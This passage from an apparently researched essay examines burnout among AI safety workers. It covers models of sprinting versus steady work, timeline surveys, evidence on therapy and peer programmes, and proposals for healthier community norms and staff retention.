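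Recovery seems the most plausible of these, at least for people who stop in time. Alterman spent about three years lying on mattresses, but plenty of people have a hard year and feel fine after a long summer. If a person doesn't wear out, *r* stays at 1, and she simply works faster. But a 30 percent gain may be optimistic. If long hours raised her output by only 3 percent, as they did for munitions workers who went from 50 to 60 hours a week, the break-even deadline would be 1.65 years.

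Higher stakes don't change which worker in this comparison saves more lives. If every unit of work saved a thousand times as many lives, both totals would be a thousand times larger. High stakes may be a reason for Hanna to give up some of her own happiness for the work, but they are no reason to think she will get more done without sleep.

### Where current forecasts fall

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading people in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees when they expected artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. Among the 48 who gave a date for a 25 percent chance, the median was 2030.

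In the model, as long as no deadline falls before the end of the sprint, only the average deadline matters, and sprinting pays if the average is under three years. Take someone at the end of 2026 who holds both median views, and move every possibility to its earliest date. A quarter of the probability then falls immediately, a quarter in three years and half in six. The average is

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.75 years,

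so she should still work at a steady pace, and in reality her average would be a good deal later. For the 22 percent of respondents who gave at least an even chance of arrival by 2030, it is closer. Someone who thought a two-year deadline and a four-year deadline equally likely would be exactly at break-even.

The arrival of artificial general intelligence isn't quite the right deadline, though. Safety work might matter most in the months after it, or might stop mattering earlier, once AI can do the research itself. Several respondents said their dates were late because the definition includes physical work, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer. AI has also advanced a great deal since February. But people who think such AI is far off are unlikely to attend a summit like this one, so the field as a whole may expect it later.

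A median also doesn't show how long the wait could be. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of an earlier date and a 10 percent chance of a later one. Someone with beliefs like these could need enough energy to last most of a career, even though she wouldn't be surprised if everything were over next year.

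Even someone who thinks disaster could well be two years away may do better at a steady pace. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, the steady worker's expected output is 5 units of work and the sprinter's is 4.4. Someone almost certain that the deadline was two years away would do better to sprint.

### What an emergency changes

Anna Salamon's 2022 LessWrong post *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Several people had told Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, that they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She compares skipping sleep, meals and exercise to borrowing from the future. This can make sense for someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but someone who has a year should probably sleep.

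Salamon also considers whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage may be right to work overly long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows that the money will solve the problem. Salamon thinks nobody knows comparably well how to make AI safe, so general abilities such as scientific knowledge, close friendships and the habit of noticing new things are more likely to turn out useful than whatever people are giving them up for. She had seen effective altruists burn themselves out on more or less random machine learning internships, and many had told her that they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies because of EA or AI safety.

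She guessed that the most dangerous period might be two years away or more than thirty. She said that her conclusion depended less on those dates than on the poor maps, so better maps might overturn it, but shorter timelines alone wouldn't. Some people in AI safety now have well-defined jobs, such as testing a particular model before its release, and for them a hard fortnight can be sensible. It is much harder to justify for someone trying to work out which research questions matter.

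Salamon also argues that people shouldn't set aside their deepest goals, including finding a partner and having children, even if they think AI risk requires it. She suspects that doing so damages their ability to care about anything, including AI risk. She says this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. She bases it on her own experience, watching others and her general picture of how people work.

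Survey estimates of the risk are a more ordinary reason to agree with her. The median respondent in the February survey put the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 at 25 percent. A 35-year-old who accepts that estimate and gives up having children for the cause will probably grow old in a world that survived.

### The best case for sprinting

A reader of Salamon's post defended a fairly high rate of burnout. He thought some people are good enough for an important team if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Even if they risked burning out and leaving alignment for good, he thought their joining might well do more good in expectation than never joining. This would be especially true if many more people were about to enter the field, because their work would then be worth more now than later.

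Sprinting does worse in the model mainly because it is compared with productive steady work. The reader's argument avoids this weakness, because if the alternative is no job at all, even a quitter's 1.95 units are better than nothing. The point about newcomers also matches one of the conditions that would put the sprinter ahead. If the value of each person's work falls in proportion to the size of the field, the field would have to grow about three and a half times by the end of the sprint to meet that condition.

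Salamon agreed that 60-hour weeks would probably produce more if a single engineering project were all that mattered and a person would be relevant to it for only a year or two, but she didn't think this was the actual situation. Someone who barely qualifies for a team adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and someone who doesn't qualify can do useful work elsewhere. A team will also want experienced members in two years. She had nothing against someone trying 60 hours for a while to see what it was like, particularly if the idea appealed to them. Another reader suggested trying several teams instead, to find a job the person could do for 60 hours a week without burning out.

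Salamon once relied on the argument about newcomers herself. In 2009 she told herself that it was all right to cut corners because she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, after which she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, she still didn't think her part was negligible.

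## Which kinds of support help, and why do people not use them?

People who accept that they are allowed to rest may still lie awake thinking about AI. They can see a therapist, take medication, hire a coach, join a peer group or call a relative. Researchers have tested several of these kinds of support thoroughly on other people, but hardly at all on people who work on AI safety.

### What respondents recommended

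Greenberg's team asked people which remedies they had tried and which had helped most. He told 80,000 Hours that therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out, based on the share of people who had tried each remedy and named it the most helpful. He gave no percentages and didn't say how many people had tried each one. If only 15 had taken medication, two people answering differently would change its share by 13 percentage points.

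The team also asked respondents what advice they would give someone like them who was about to enter their field. Besides working at a sustainable pace, many recommended having friends outside the community. Greenberg, who lives in New York, agreed. On some visits to the Bay Area, he was shocked that he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events. Others advised newcomers to act before burning out, at early signs such as waking up stressed every day, sleeping badly or losing a little motivation.

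These reports can't show that therapy caused anyone's recovery. People tend to start therapy when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better three months later anyway. A respondent who also got a kinder manager that month might credit the therapist for the improvement. Asking for the most helpful remedy also favours memorable ones, so a daily walk could help everybody a little and nobody would name it.

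Randomised trials provide good evidence that therapy and medication help, but mostly in people with depression or anxiety disorders. Few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have either condition, so the trials are weaker evidence of what would help someone who feels tired and guilty but is otherwise well.

### When weighing the evidence doesn't help

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. In one common exercise, the client writes down the evidence for and against a fear. For example, a man whose friend hasn't replied to a message may fear that the friend no longer likes him. He remembers that they had a good dinner last week and that the friend is always slow to reply, and he feels better.

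The exercise works for him because his fear went beyond his evidence. Suppose Hanna has read about AI for years and puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She can list more evidence on both sides than her therapist could, and she will probably still say 25 percent. She will have learned only that her therapist suspects her of exaggerating. Greenberg thinks this is the wrong approach for people who have already thought hard about the evidence, and that sceptical friends often make the same mistake.

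In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov describes an anxious woman he calls Bella, who doesn't know whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, and she becomes more anxious because now even her therapist doesn't understand her.

The exercise is still worth doing, though. Hanna may also believe that her colleagues think she is a fraud, or that the project will collapse if she takes Sunday off. She has probably examined those beliefs much less carefully than her views on AI, and they may well be false. Imposter syndrome was about as common as burnout in the survey, so a therapist can find plenty of thoughts to test without disputing the risk of extinction.

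For the fear of catastrophe itself, Greenberg recommends courage to some people and acceptance to others. By acceptance he means that a person stops mentally rebelling against a possibility but keeps trying to prevent it. He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but has a small chance of surviving if she does everything right. She can admit that she will probably die and still go to every treatment. If she insists that everything will be fine, she may skip treatment, and she will have to keep pushing away the thought of dying.

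Greenberg illustrates the benefit with a bank balance. A man who lost $3,000 of his $10,000 to a scam winces whenever he sees the remaining $7,000. If he had started with $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall, he would be delighted to see the same balance. Similarly, someone who compares each day with the safe future she expected at twenty will keep feeling the loss until her expectations change.

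Similarly, Luisa Rodriguez lets herself feel sad about the possible worlds in which nobody could have prevented disaster. She then acts as though she lives in one where her work could matter, without having to believe that this world is likely.

Acceptance and commitment therapy, a newer relative of CBT, combines the same two elements. Therapists already use it with people who have cancer or chronic pain, whose fears are often realistic, but nobody seems to have tested it on people who fear AI.

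### Finding a therapist who understands

The EA Mental Health Navigator, a website for effective altruists, lists about 80 therapists and coaches. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog have a similar list. One member of the AI safety community who was looking for a therapist knew of both lists but didn't find them very helpful. Any one client can use only some of the listings, because she needs someone who has free hours and charges a price she can afford, and a therapist must also be licensed where she lives. Coaches usually need no licence and can work across borders. They help clients with goals, habits and decisions, but they aren't a substitute for a doctor when someone is depressed.

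Ramaiz (2026), a clinician, in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, describes people in AI spending their first few therapy sessions explaining their job and why it frightens them. Ramaiz plans to give licensed therapists two free online classes in January 2027, then publish a directory of those who finish, focusing on California, New York and London. At $100 to $200 an hour, three sessions spent explaining cost a client $300 to $600, so even a short training could save clients money. Finishing the classes won't show that a therapist is good, which is presumably why Ramaiz is also asking clients to nominate therapists they liked.

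A therapist from inside the community doesn't need it explained, but may know the client's boss. Leverage Research is a warning against going too far in that direction, because its members often got therapy from the same group that gave them work and housing. But people who have signed confidentiality agreements or work on information they consider dangerous may feel unable to tell an outside therapist what is upsetting them. It isn't clear whether any AI company forbids its staff to discuss their work with a therapist. An employee who is unsure could ask the company, or could talk about her fear and exhaustion without the technical details.

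### Guided peer groups

Rethink Wellbeing's main programme, the CBT Lab, costs much less to run than individual therapy. In the format for the coming winter (Rethink Wellbeing, 2026), each participant joins four to six peers and a trained volunteer online for 90 minutes, once a week for eight weeks and again in week twelve. Reading and practice between sessions bring the total to four or five hours a week. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Grants cover the cost, and participants get back a $200 deposit if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. People with little money pay a smaller deposit.

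The techniques come from third-wave CBT, which puts more weight on acceptance and mindfulness and less on disproving thoughts. This approach should suit someone like Bella better than the exercise her therapist tried.

Rethink Wellbeing's first evidence for its claim of four to eight extra productive hours a week came from 42 effective altruists who took the course in 2023. They filled in a standard questionnaire about their work over the previous seven days. On average they had worked 23 hours a week before the course and 28 after it, and they said mental health problems impaired their work 13 percent less. The organisation added the two together:

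5 + 0.13 × 28 ≈ 8.6 hours a week.

More than half of this gain comes from working longer hours. That may suit a student who goes from 23 hours a week to 28, but a researcher who already works 55 shouldn't hope for five more. The smaller part, which comes from being less impaired while working, is closer to what she needs. Irish patients who took online CBT improved by 6 to 9 percent on the same questionnaire.

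Rethink Wellbeing warned that these results might not be causal and said it would run a randomised trial in 2024, but the study it registered that year was not randomised. Its *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program* describes a comparison of four versions of the programme, with about 150 participants who choose their own version. One version replaces the group with a buddy, one has three sessions instead of nine, and one teaches a different kind of therapy. All participants get some form of help, know which form they are getting, and rate their own mental health and productivity. A study like this could suggest that the cheaper versions do about as well as the original, but it can't show how people would have fared with no programme.

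That gap matters because people sign up for help when they are doing badly. Suppose participants join when their distress is one standard deviation above average (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread), and that scores twelve weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6. With no treatment, their expected improvement is

(1 − 0.6) × 1 = 0.4 standard deviations.

Rethink Wellbeing reported moderate improvements for the 42 people, which by convention means an effect size of about 0.5. With these invented but typical figures, most of that improvement would have happened with time alone.

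The organisation has since collected data on more than 230 people and submitted a paper with university partners. It now says that participants chose their own format, that there was no untreated group, and that the changes "are not causal estimates". Rethink Wellbeing (2026) also reports that 2025 participants gained about eight working hours a week, six of them "impactful", and that their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by 20 to 30 percent. This was the third year with similar results. Participants seem to feel reliably better after the course, but repeating a study without a control group can't show why.

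The programme could still be worth joining if its true effect is much smaller than claimed. It takes about 54 hours. If Hanna took them all out of her working time and gained only two productive hours a week, she would recover the time after 27 weeks. The organisation's early cost-effectiveness estimates relied on gains lasting a year and a half, but its published measurements from 2023 stopped four weeks after the course.

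One reader of the 2023 results worried that promoting therapy as a way to get more done would add to the pressure that makes people ill. Rethink Wellbeing replied by quoting its programme manager, who agreed that basing self-worth on productivity is bad for people. The manager said that talk of productivity attracts effective altruists to the course, which then works on their belief that their worth depends on it. This seems reasonable as long as the course does work on that belief. Someone like Tyler Alterman, who watched films in the hope that they would recharge him faster, could easily treat a therapy group the same way.

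### Trials in other professions

The studies of doctors are much better. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 20 controlled comparisons covering 1,550 physicians. Some interventions, such as mindfulness courses or training in coping and communication, were for individuals. Others changed the organisation, mostly its schedules and workloads.

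| Kind of measure | Reduction in burnout, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Individual | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Organisational | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.62 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician was less burned out than about 57 percent of the control group after an individual measure, and about 67 percent after an organisational one. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The gap between the two kinds is 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.49 if the estimates are independent. Organisational measures therefore probably worked better, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The two kinds were also tested in different hospitals, and a hospital willing to cut shifts may differ from others in ways that also affect burnout.

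The result supports the reader who told Julian Hazell that ordinary working conditions deserve more attention. It may not carry over fully to AI safety, because a hospital sets its doctors' shifts, but the hour Hanna spends reading about a new model in bed isn't scheduled work and could continue even if her employer halved her workload.

Newer research on individual measures has had mixed results. Tamminga, Emal and colleagues (2023), in *Individual-level interventions for reducing occupational stress in healthcare workers*, reviewed 117 studies with about 11,000 participants. Techniques that focus on the experience of stress, such as CBT, reduced it by about 0.37 standard deviations in the first three months and 0.43 over the rest of the year, though the reviewers had low confidence in these estimates. Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*,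 compared 46,336 British workers and found that those who had used resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps had no better wellbeing than those who hadn't.

Fleming's survey measured people only once, so it could miss a real benefit. If stressed people are the ones who sign up for a course, they may look no better than their colleagues even when it has helped them. The same pattern could make Rethink Wellbeing's before-and-after studies overstate the benefit, because people who sign up when they are stressed often improve anyway. The controlled trials avoid both problems and suggest a small to moderate benefit.

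### Why so few people come

In a 2026 EA Forum post, a coach who had spent a decade in EA was puzzled by how few enquiries came from the community when so many providers were available. A Slack channel for EA coaches and therapists had 122 members, and the Navigator listed 80 providers. But in nearly five years of coaching, the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community outside EA conferences, and had taken on fewer than half of them.

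One coach having openings doesn't show that other coaches do, and this one admitted to not pursuing clients. A person working in mental health replied to the same post that clinicians are too scarce and too burned out for many more of them to specialise. They could both be right, if coaches have openings and therapists don't. There does seem to be demand. Rethink Wellbeing reports that 74 percent of effective altruists with poor mental health have unmet needs, although in 2023 it gave the same figure for effective altruists in general.

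The gap between wanting help and getting it also exists outside AI safety. In Nature's survey, slightly more postdocs had wanted help but not sought it than had sought it. Beliefs about AI therefore can't fully explain the gap.

Cost is an obvious barrier to individual therapy. Fifty sessions a year at $150 each come to $7,500, a lot for someone living on short grants. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* says that many small organisations can't afford wellbeing budgets, and that more than 75 people joined its programmes at low or no cost in 2024. But cost can't explain why free places are hard to fill. The organisation's operations lead said in 2026 that its main constraint was reaching people.

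That makes lack of awareness a more promising explanation. Rethink Wellbeing advertises mainly on the forums, in Slack channels and through organisations where it already has contacts. A test engineer who never reads the EA Forum may not know the programme exists. A few fellowships could easily test this by emailing every fellow a link and counting the applications. If hardly anyone applied, there would have to be another reason.

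Guilt may be one reason people don't use support. Rethink Wellbeing says it still often encounters an aversion to self-care among effective altruists, despite many forum posts in favour of self-care. Spending five hours a week on one's own mind can seem self-indulgent to someone who feels that no amount of work is enough. The promise of extra productive hours partly addresses this concern, and if guilt is the main obstacle, it should attract people who would not seek support just to feel better.

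There is less evidence about stigma. Someone asked Rethink Wellbeing how it handles participants who are afraid of being judged by the group. That fear is reasonable in a small field, where a peer who hears about Hanna's panic attacks may review her grant application a few months later. A therapist with no links to the field would suit her better than a group of effective altruists, even if she had to explain what alignment is.

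All of these explanations assume that people know they need help. makataomu (2026), in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, describes having depressive feelings, suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem for many years, and repeatedly mistaking the signs for a lack of discipline. The post is for early-career people trying to enter AI safety from places with few others in the field. Someone who thinks she is lazy will look for a better to-do list instead of opening a directory of therapists, however good, or applying for a free course that she doesn't think is meant for her.

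This is one person's experience, but it explains more than cost does about why people don't use support, and it is the most dangerous of the explanations. Depression makes it hard to concentrate and get started, which can feel like a lack of willpower. Someone who works far from any office may also have no colleague to notice that she has changed. A peer group isn't enough for someone with suicidal thoughts, who needs a doctor or a crisis line straight away, and Rethink Wellbeing's registered trial excludes people in acute crisis.

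makataomu put off writing the post for about six months, partly because timelines seemed too short for it to be worth it.

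## What would a mutually beneficial community look like?

Therapy and peer groups help individuals, who then return to the same jobs and expectations. Several members of the community would rather change those jobs and expectations. They argue in different ways that joining the community should leave people better off by their own standards, and that this would also benefit the work.

### Two ways to hold a group together

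Some groups depend mainly on members sacrificing time and money for the cause. In other groups, members also get something for themselves, such as good pay, skills, friends or security. The difference matters most when members start to have doubts.

Suppose belonging costs a member *c* in effort and lost opportunities, she gets *p* out of it for herself, and she values her contribution to the cause at *m*. She stays as long as

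*p* + *m* ≥ *c*.

Suppose *c* and *m* are both 10. If she gets only 2 for herself, she leaves once *m* falls below 8, which could happen in one discouraging year. If she gets 8, she stays unless *m* falls below 2. A group that gives its members 8 will keep more of them through bad years, though some of them will hardly care about the cause any more.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but strictness made no clear difference to how long secular ones lasted. Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) suggests that this is because believers may expect their god to reward their sacrifices, whereas members of a secular group can only hope for earthly rewards, such as friends they can trust, and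 these have to be worth more than what they give up.

AI safety is a secular cause, so its community probably can't make itself last just by demanding more of its members. But the comparison is loose, because AI safety researchers, like religious believers, work for an enormous reward that nobody can check for years, and this may keep them loyal despite large sacrifices. Their community also doesn't need to last for generations, only until the danger has passed.

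### Only one self to give

mingyuan's *Self-sacrifice is a scarce resource* argues against relying on sacrifice. She moved to the Bay Area straight after college and shared a makeshift four-bedroom apartment with five other people. She lived mostly on a box of oatmeal that the previous tenants had left behind, because she didn't think it was morally permissible to spend money. She and her housemates did little except work. Then she met some Australians who, in the early days of EA, had eaten out of the garbage and slept seven to a hallway so that they could donate everything they earned. She felt bad that she wasn't doing more.

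She starts with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. She imagines that she could save all six by jumping in front of it. But the world's problems are like millions of trolleys, and she can jump only once. She concludes that "you can't make a policy out of self-sacrifice".

This doesn't show that jumping would be wrong because, as Singer would point out, six lives are worth just as much when millions of others are in danger. It works better as advice to a community, because a community that encourages its most devoted members to exhaust themselves will soon have none left. One reader objected that armies can't function unless some people will risk their lives, but also had a low opinion of generals who send untrained recruits to clear minefields.

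mingyuan doesn't object to every cost. She knows AI safety researchers who would have loved to be physicists if the world were different, and she regrets living far from her parents as they grow older. But she and these researchers enjoy their lives, whereas the oatmeal and the apartment simply made hers worse. *Cost not sacrifice* makes a similar distinction. Its writer grew up Catholic and used to think of altruism as putting the good above one's own wants.

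Another reader remembered riding with Bay Area rationalists in a car that didn't have enough seatbelts. The group made sure that someone they considered especially important got one, and the reader went without. The drive was short and the reader didn't much mind the danger, but they regretted accepting that their own safety mattered less and wished they had stayed behind.

### What earns admiration

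Julian Hazell suggests that the community stop rewarding "hardcoreness" so strongly. He doesn't say how, but a director could take all of her holiday and tell everyone about it, and a funder could ignore working hours when it asks for references. In the working-hours game, these changes would reduce the standing that Hanna and Tom gain from a long week.

Nobody has tested the idea in AI safety, but norms of this kind can change. In *Increasing Demandingness in EA* (2022), Jeff Kaufman noted that EA organisations were paying better and that people focused less on frugality. He linked this to the movement having more money, so the change isn't evidence that arguing against a norm can change it.

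Being the first to object is also awkward. A reader of mingyuan's essay pointed out that it is hard to criticise someone who seems to be giving up a lot. If Hanna's director tells Tom to go home at six, people may conclude that Tom is more committed than the director.

### Promises with a limit

Guilt has no natural stopping point, so some people have proposed an artificial one. *The 10% Pledge* describes the best-known example, Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10 percent of one's income to effective charities. The organisation reports that 11,222 people in 118 countries have taken it.

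Scott Alexander defends a limit of 10 percent of income in an essay for people who feel they can never do enough. He argues that most people will feel guilty and do nothing if being a good person requires giving everything, but many will give 10 percent if that is enough. People only need to agree on a number, he says, and effective altruists have already agreed on this one, though he doesn't claim it is special. He adds that if everyone in the world gave 10 percent, charities would receive about $7 trillion a year, far more than the $100 billion or so a year that ending global poverty would cost.

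Berg (2024) points out that even some supporters of the 10 percent standard admit it is arbitrary. She quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can and helped choose the figure. He sees no philosophically privileged stopping point until people are doing almost everything they can. In *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?*, the organisation calls the figure a balance between significant and achievable, and says it is just a minimum. An anxious donor could easily read that as a reason to feel guilty even when giving 11 percent.

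Alexander could accept most of this, since he defends the limit by its effects on many people. If 30 people in a group of 100 followed a norm of giving 10 percent, they would together give three full incomes. A norm of giving 60 percent would raise more only if more than five people followed it. By the same reasoning, a 40-hour weekly limit on work could be useful if it kept enough people in the field, even if the forty-first hour would do some good.

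Kaufman explains why this became harder when EA turned from donations to careers. He imagined that persuading one donor to change careers would put off *N* others, who would stop donating. In 2012 he would have accepted an *N* of about 3, in 2015 about 30, and in 2022 about 300. He based the last figure on rough guesses that a year of such a career was worth $3 million and a year of one pledge $10,000. It is hard to tell someone that 10 percent is enough when a career seems to be worth 300 times as much. Kaufman didn't know how to encourage people who would thrive in such careers without discouraging everyone else.

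Kaufman compares one year of work with one year of giving, which leaves out how long each lasts. If the new researcher burns out after a year, while each donor would have given for ten, she contributes $3 million and each donor $100,000, so *N* is 30. His figures therefore give much weaker support for pushing people into demanding careers if the push shortens those careers.

A limit on work could be a fixed term. Hanna might promise two years, after which she could leave with everyone's thanks. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* has some encouraging evidence for trying a commitment first. People are abandoning the 10 percent pledge faster than previously estimated, but those who begin with a temporary Trial Pledge and then take the full one stay much longer than average. Part of the reason must be that people who disliked giving dropped out during the trial, but that is still useful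 because they found out before making a lifelong promise.

A fixed term should bind the employer more than the employee. A four-month grant has a definite end too, but it keeps people awake at night because they don't know what comes next.

### Advice for the reader's own good

One commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* wanted more "selfish-oriented" career resources. People choosing a university or an ordinary job can find advice on how to get in, earn good money, enjoy the work and avoid burning out. The commenter complained that advice on AI safety careers is always written partly to serve the interests of the whole EA project, and thought this could easily burn people out.

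A guide written only in the reader's interest might tell Ines that fellowships reject most applicants, that many fellows soon have to find more funding, and what people who gave up are doing now. It would treat a relaxed job in machine learning as a good outcome. Such a guide should help with insecurity and the feeling that leaving is a betrayal, although there is no evidence yet that it would. The people who run training programmes may not be the best ones to write it, because they need applicants.

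The post proposes developing people instead of ranking them. Its writer thinks most people can improve far more than the community expects, mainly because few of them try very hard. A commenter replied that people differ in how fast they learn, and estimated learning ten times as much from an hour of drawing practice as from an hour of basketball. This view is less harsh than giving each person a fixed score, but it still implies that some people should stop. The commenter added that the field has already tried many ways of training researchers, and that getting meaningful work out of it has been difficult.

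The same commenter worried less about people who find the work exciting than about those who do it out of a vague sense of obligation and aren't good at it. Someone else listed the people a growing field needs besides researchers, including organisers, managers, accountants and security specialists. A mentor who knows that Ines hates research but loves running events can help her more than one who only knows that she ranks fortieth.

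### Managers, contracts and peers

Hazell also suggests training managers to support their staff, and the Generator resident wants the field to put more effort into clear expectations, feedback and follow-through. Longer grants would mean fewer repeated applications. These proposals have the best evidence, although it comes from other jobs. In the trials with physicians, changes to schedules and workloads reduced burnout more than courses for individuals did. The main drawback is the cost. A funder that extends grants from four months to twelve without a bigger budget can make only a third as many, and the people it turns down will be worse off.

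Hazell proposes lightly facilitated groups that meet regularly to give emotional support to people who feel alone with the problem. A reader who had worked in another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people responsible for similar safety problems at several organisations compared what they were seeing, as far as competition allowed. Nobody intended the meetings as support, but the reader no longer felt like the only person trying to make sense of the problem.

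Working groups like these might reach people who would never join a support group, because going to a working group counts as work. A tester at a company and a tester at a government institute could discuss how to cope with a release deadline without revealing anything secret. The evidence is one person's memory, though, and companies would have to agree on what their staff may share. As a cheaper option, another reader suggested paying for places in local sports leagues and sending sign-up links to AI safety organisations, which the reader guessed would cost a few thousand dollars.

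### Friends outside the field

Many people in Greenberg's survey advised newcomers to keep friends outside the community. These friendships help protect against losing everything at once, since Hanna's friendship with someone from school doesn't depend on her getting her next grant. Friends outside the community can also tell her how her plans sound to someone who doesn't share her assumptions.

The field makes this difficult. Transformer describes it as a parallel universe in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". Part of the reason is urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects human-level AI in two years may not want to spend time writing papers. That person may also be reluctant to travel home for family events, such as a cousin's birthday.

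The Generator resident planned to interview people in AI safety in autumn 2026 about their families, partners and old friends, and to interview some of those relatives and friends too. People who knew someone before she joined the field may notice changes that her colleagues miss. They may also take the risk from AI seriously and still think she was wrong to drop out of university. If the first ten interviews suggested that most relationships were fine, the resident would worry less.

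### Leaving without disgrace

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that people should be "socially-allowed to step back", and that others should support them while they work out what else to do. This applies most directly to the people Torges describes, who burn out because they can't imagine leaving. For example, an employer could promise every departing researcher two months' pay and an honest reference, and keep inviting them to the summer party.

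The promise might help even people who never use it, since Torges would expect some relief as soon as a person believes she could leave. It would also help employers judge whether people like their jobs. If Hanna stays when she could easily leave, her director has a reason to think she likes the job. But if she stays because all her friends would be disappointed in her for leaving, the director won't know whether she likes it until she stops coming in.

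### Should friends and colleagues be the same people?

Most of these proposals assume that one community will go on providing both work and friendship. In *The Craft is Not The Community*, Constantin (2017) argued for separating them. She saw the rationalist community in Berkeley as a haven for people who didn't fit in elsewhere, with shared houses, neighbours who were friends, and early plans for mutual aid. She loved it and wanted to raise children there, but thought it was bad at projects aimed at the outside world.

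Constantin thought a project and a neighbourhood need opposite rules. A project has to reject people who aren't good enough and expect results from the rest, so it can't promise anyone a refuge in a crisis. A neighbourhood exists for its residents and can't dismiss them. She worked on treatments for disease at a company with no connection to the community, and thought AI research projects should likewise hire the strongest scientists available, regardless of their social ties.

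A rationalist in New York replied in alarm. The writer argued that, if Constantin was right about Berkeley, some of the people best able to save the world had weakened the groups in their home cities by leaving to join a culture devoted to living well. The writer was glad they were happy and agreed that unhappiness and burnout were no way to save the world, but insisted that saving the world should remain what the community honoured most, even among members who weren't working on it. This is close to the kind of admiration Hazell wants to reduce.

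In *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, Raymond Arnold distinguishes the Mission, the effort to make sure that humanity flourishes, from the Village, a home for the people who have gathered around the Mission. He thinks both suffer because everyone is on a single status ladder, which runs from newcomers without friends up to people who regularly deal with billionaires. Someone who would feel secure in an ordinary town compares herself with the people at the top, and everyone is too busy to sit around and become friends. He proposes a second ladder, on which people could earn respect for helping to raise their neighbours' children or hosting a good dinner every week.

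Arnold doesn't think the Village could survive on its own. He had watched several communities of atheists fail because nothing in particular held them together, and he thinks the Berkeley Village gets much of its energy from the Mission. In return, the Village gives people a place to explore the Mission for years and then decide that it isn't for them, without having wasted those years or having to deceive themselves.

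Constantin's argument is most convincing for decisions that involve power. If Hanna's employer dismisses her for poor work, she will need her friends, and she won't have them if her employer and her friends are the same six people. Completely separating work from friendship seems unrealistic, since people in every field make friends at work. But a funder can bar reviewers from judging their housemates' applications, and an employer can choose not to house its employees.

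### Two recruits or fewer departures

Suppose an institute with 30 researchers has an extra $400,000 a year. It could hire two more researchers at $200,000 each, including overheads. Or it could hire a full-time manager for the staff and spend the rest on longer contracts and on cover for people who take leave.

Assume that a fifth of the researchers leave each year. Each departure costs one year of a person's work, counting the vacancy, the replacement's slow start and the time colleagues spend on interviews. At the moment, six people leave a year, and the institute gets 30 − 6 = 24 person-years of research done. With two more researchers and the same rate of turnover, it would get

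32 − 0.2 × 32 = 25.6 person-years.

To match that with 30 researchers, it could lose no more than 4.4 people a year, or 14.7 percent of the staff. So the manager and longer contracts are a better use of the money if they raise yearly retention from 80 percent to more than 85.3 percent.

In general, if turnover is now *q* and each departure costs *k* years of work, the second option wins when turnover falls below

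(32/30)*q* − 2/(30*k*).

| Turnover now | Each departure costs 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | below 4.0% | below 6.5% |
| 20% | below 8.0% | below 14.7% | below 17.2% |
| 30% | below 18.7% | below 25.3% | below 27.8% |

An institute should hire the two researchers if it rarely loses anyone or can replace people within weeks. An institute that loses 1.6 years with each experienced person who leaves needs only a small improvement.

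In the central case, the institute has to prevent 1.6 of its six yearly departures, or about 27 percent, which is a lot. When West asked about 20 people why others had left EA, five named burnout or mental health. If burnout caused a quarter of the institute's departures, preventing all of those would still fall slightly short. The institute would also have to keep some people who would otherwise leave because of a bad manager or an expiring contract, and it is spending the money on those problems.

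Better management might also help those who would have stayed anyway. If everyone got 2 percent more done, turnover would have to fall only to 16.3 percent. If they got 6.7 percent more done, it wouldn't have to fall at all. Extra leave has the opposite effect when nobody covers for it. One more week off for each researcher, out of 46 working weeks, would reduce the work done by about 0.65 person-years, and turnover would have to fall to 12.5 percent instead of 14.7 percent.

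A funder should calculate this differently from a director, because if Hanna leaves for another AI safety organisation, the field hasn't lost a researcher even though the institute has. Neither the funder nor the director will find out quickly whether the money reduced departures. With 30 researchers, the number of departures can easily vary by two from year to year by chance. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the annual departure rate from 20 to 14.7 percent, the institute would need roughly 26 years of records before the change and 26 after it. To get an answer sooner, about two dozen institutes would have to pool their records.

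### What could go wrong

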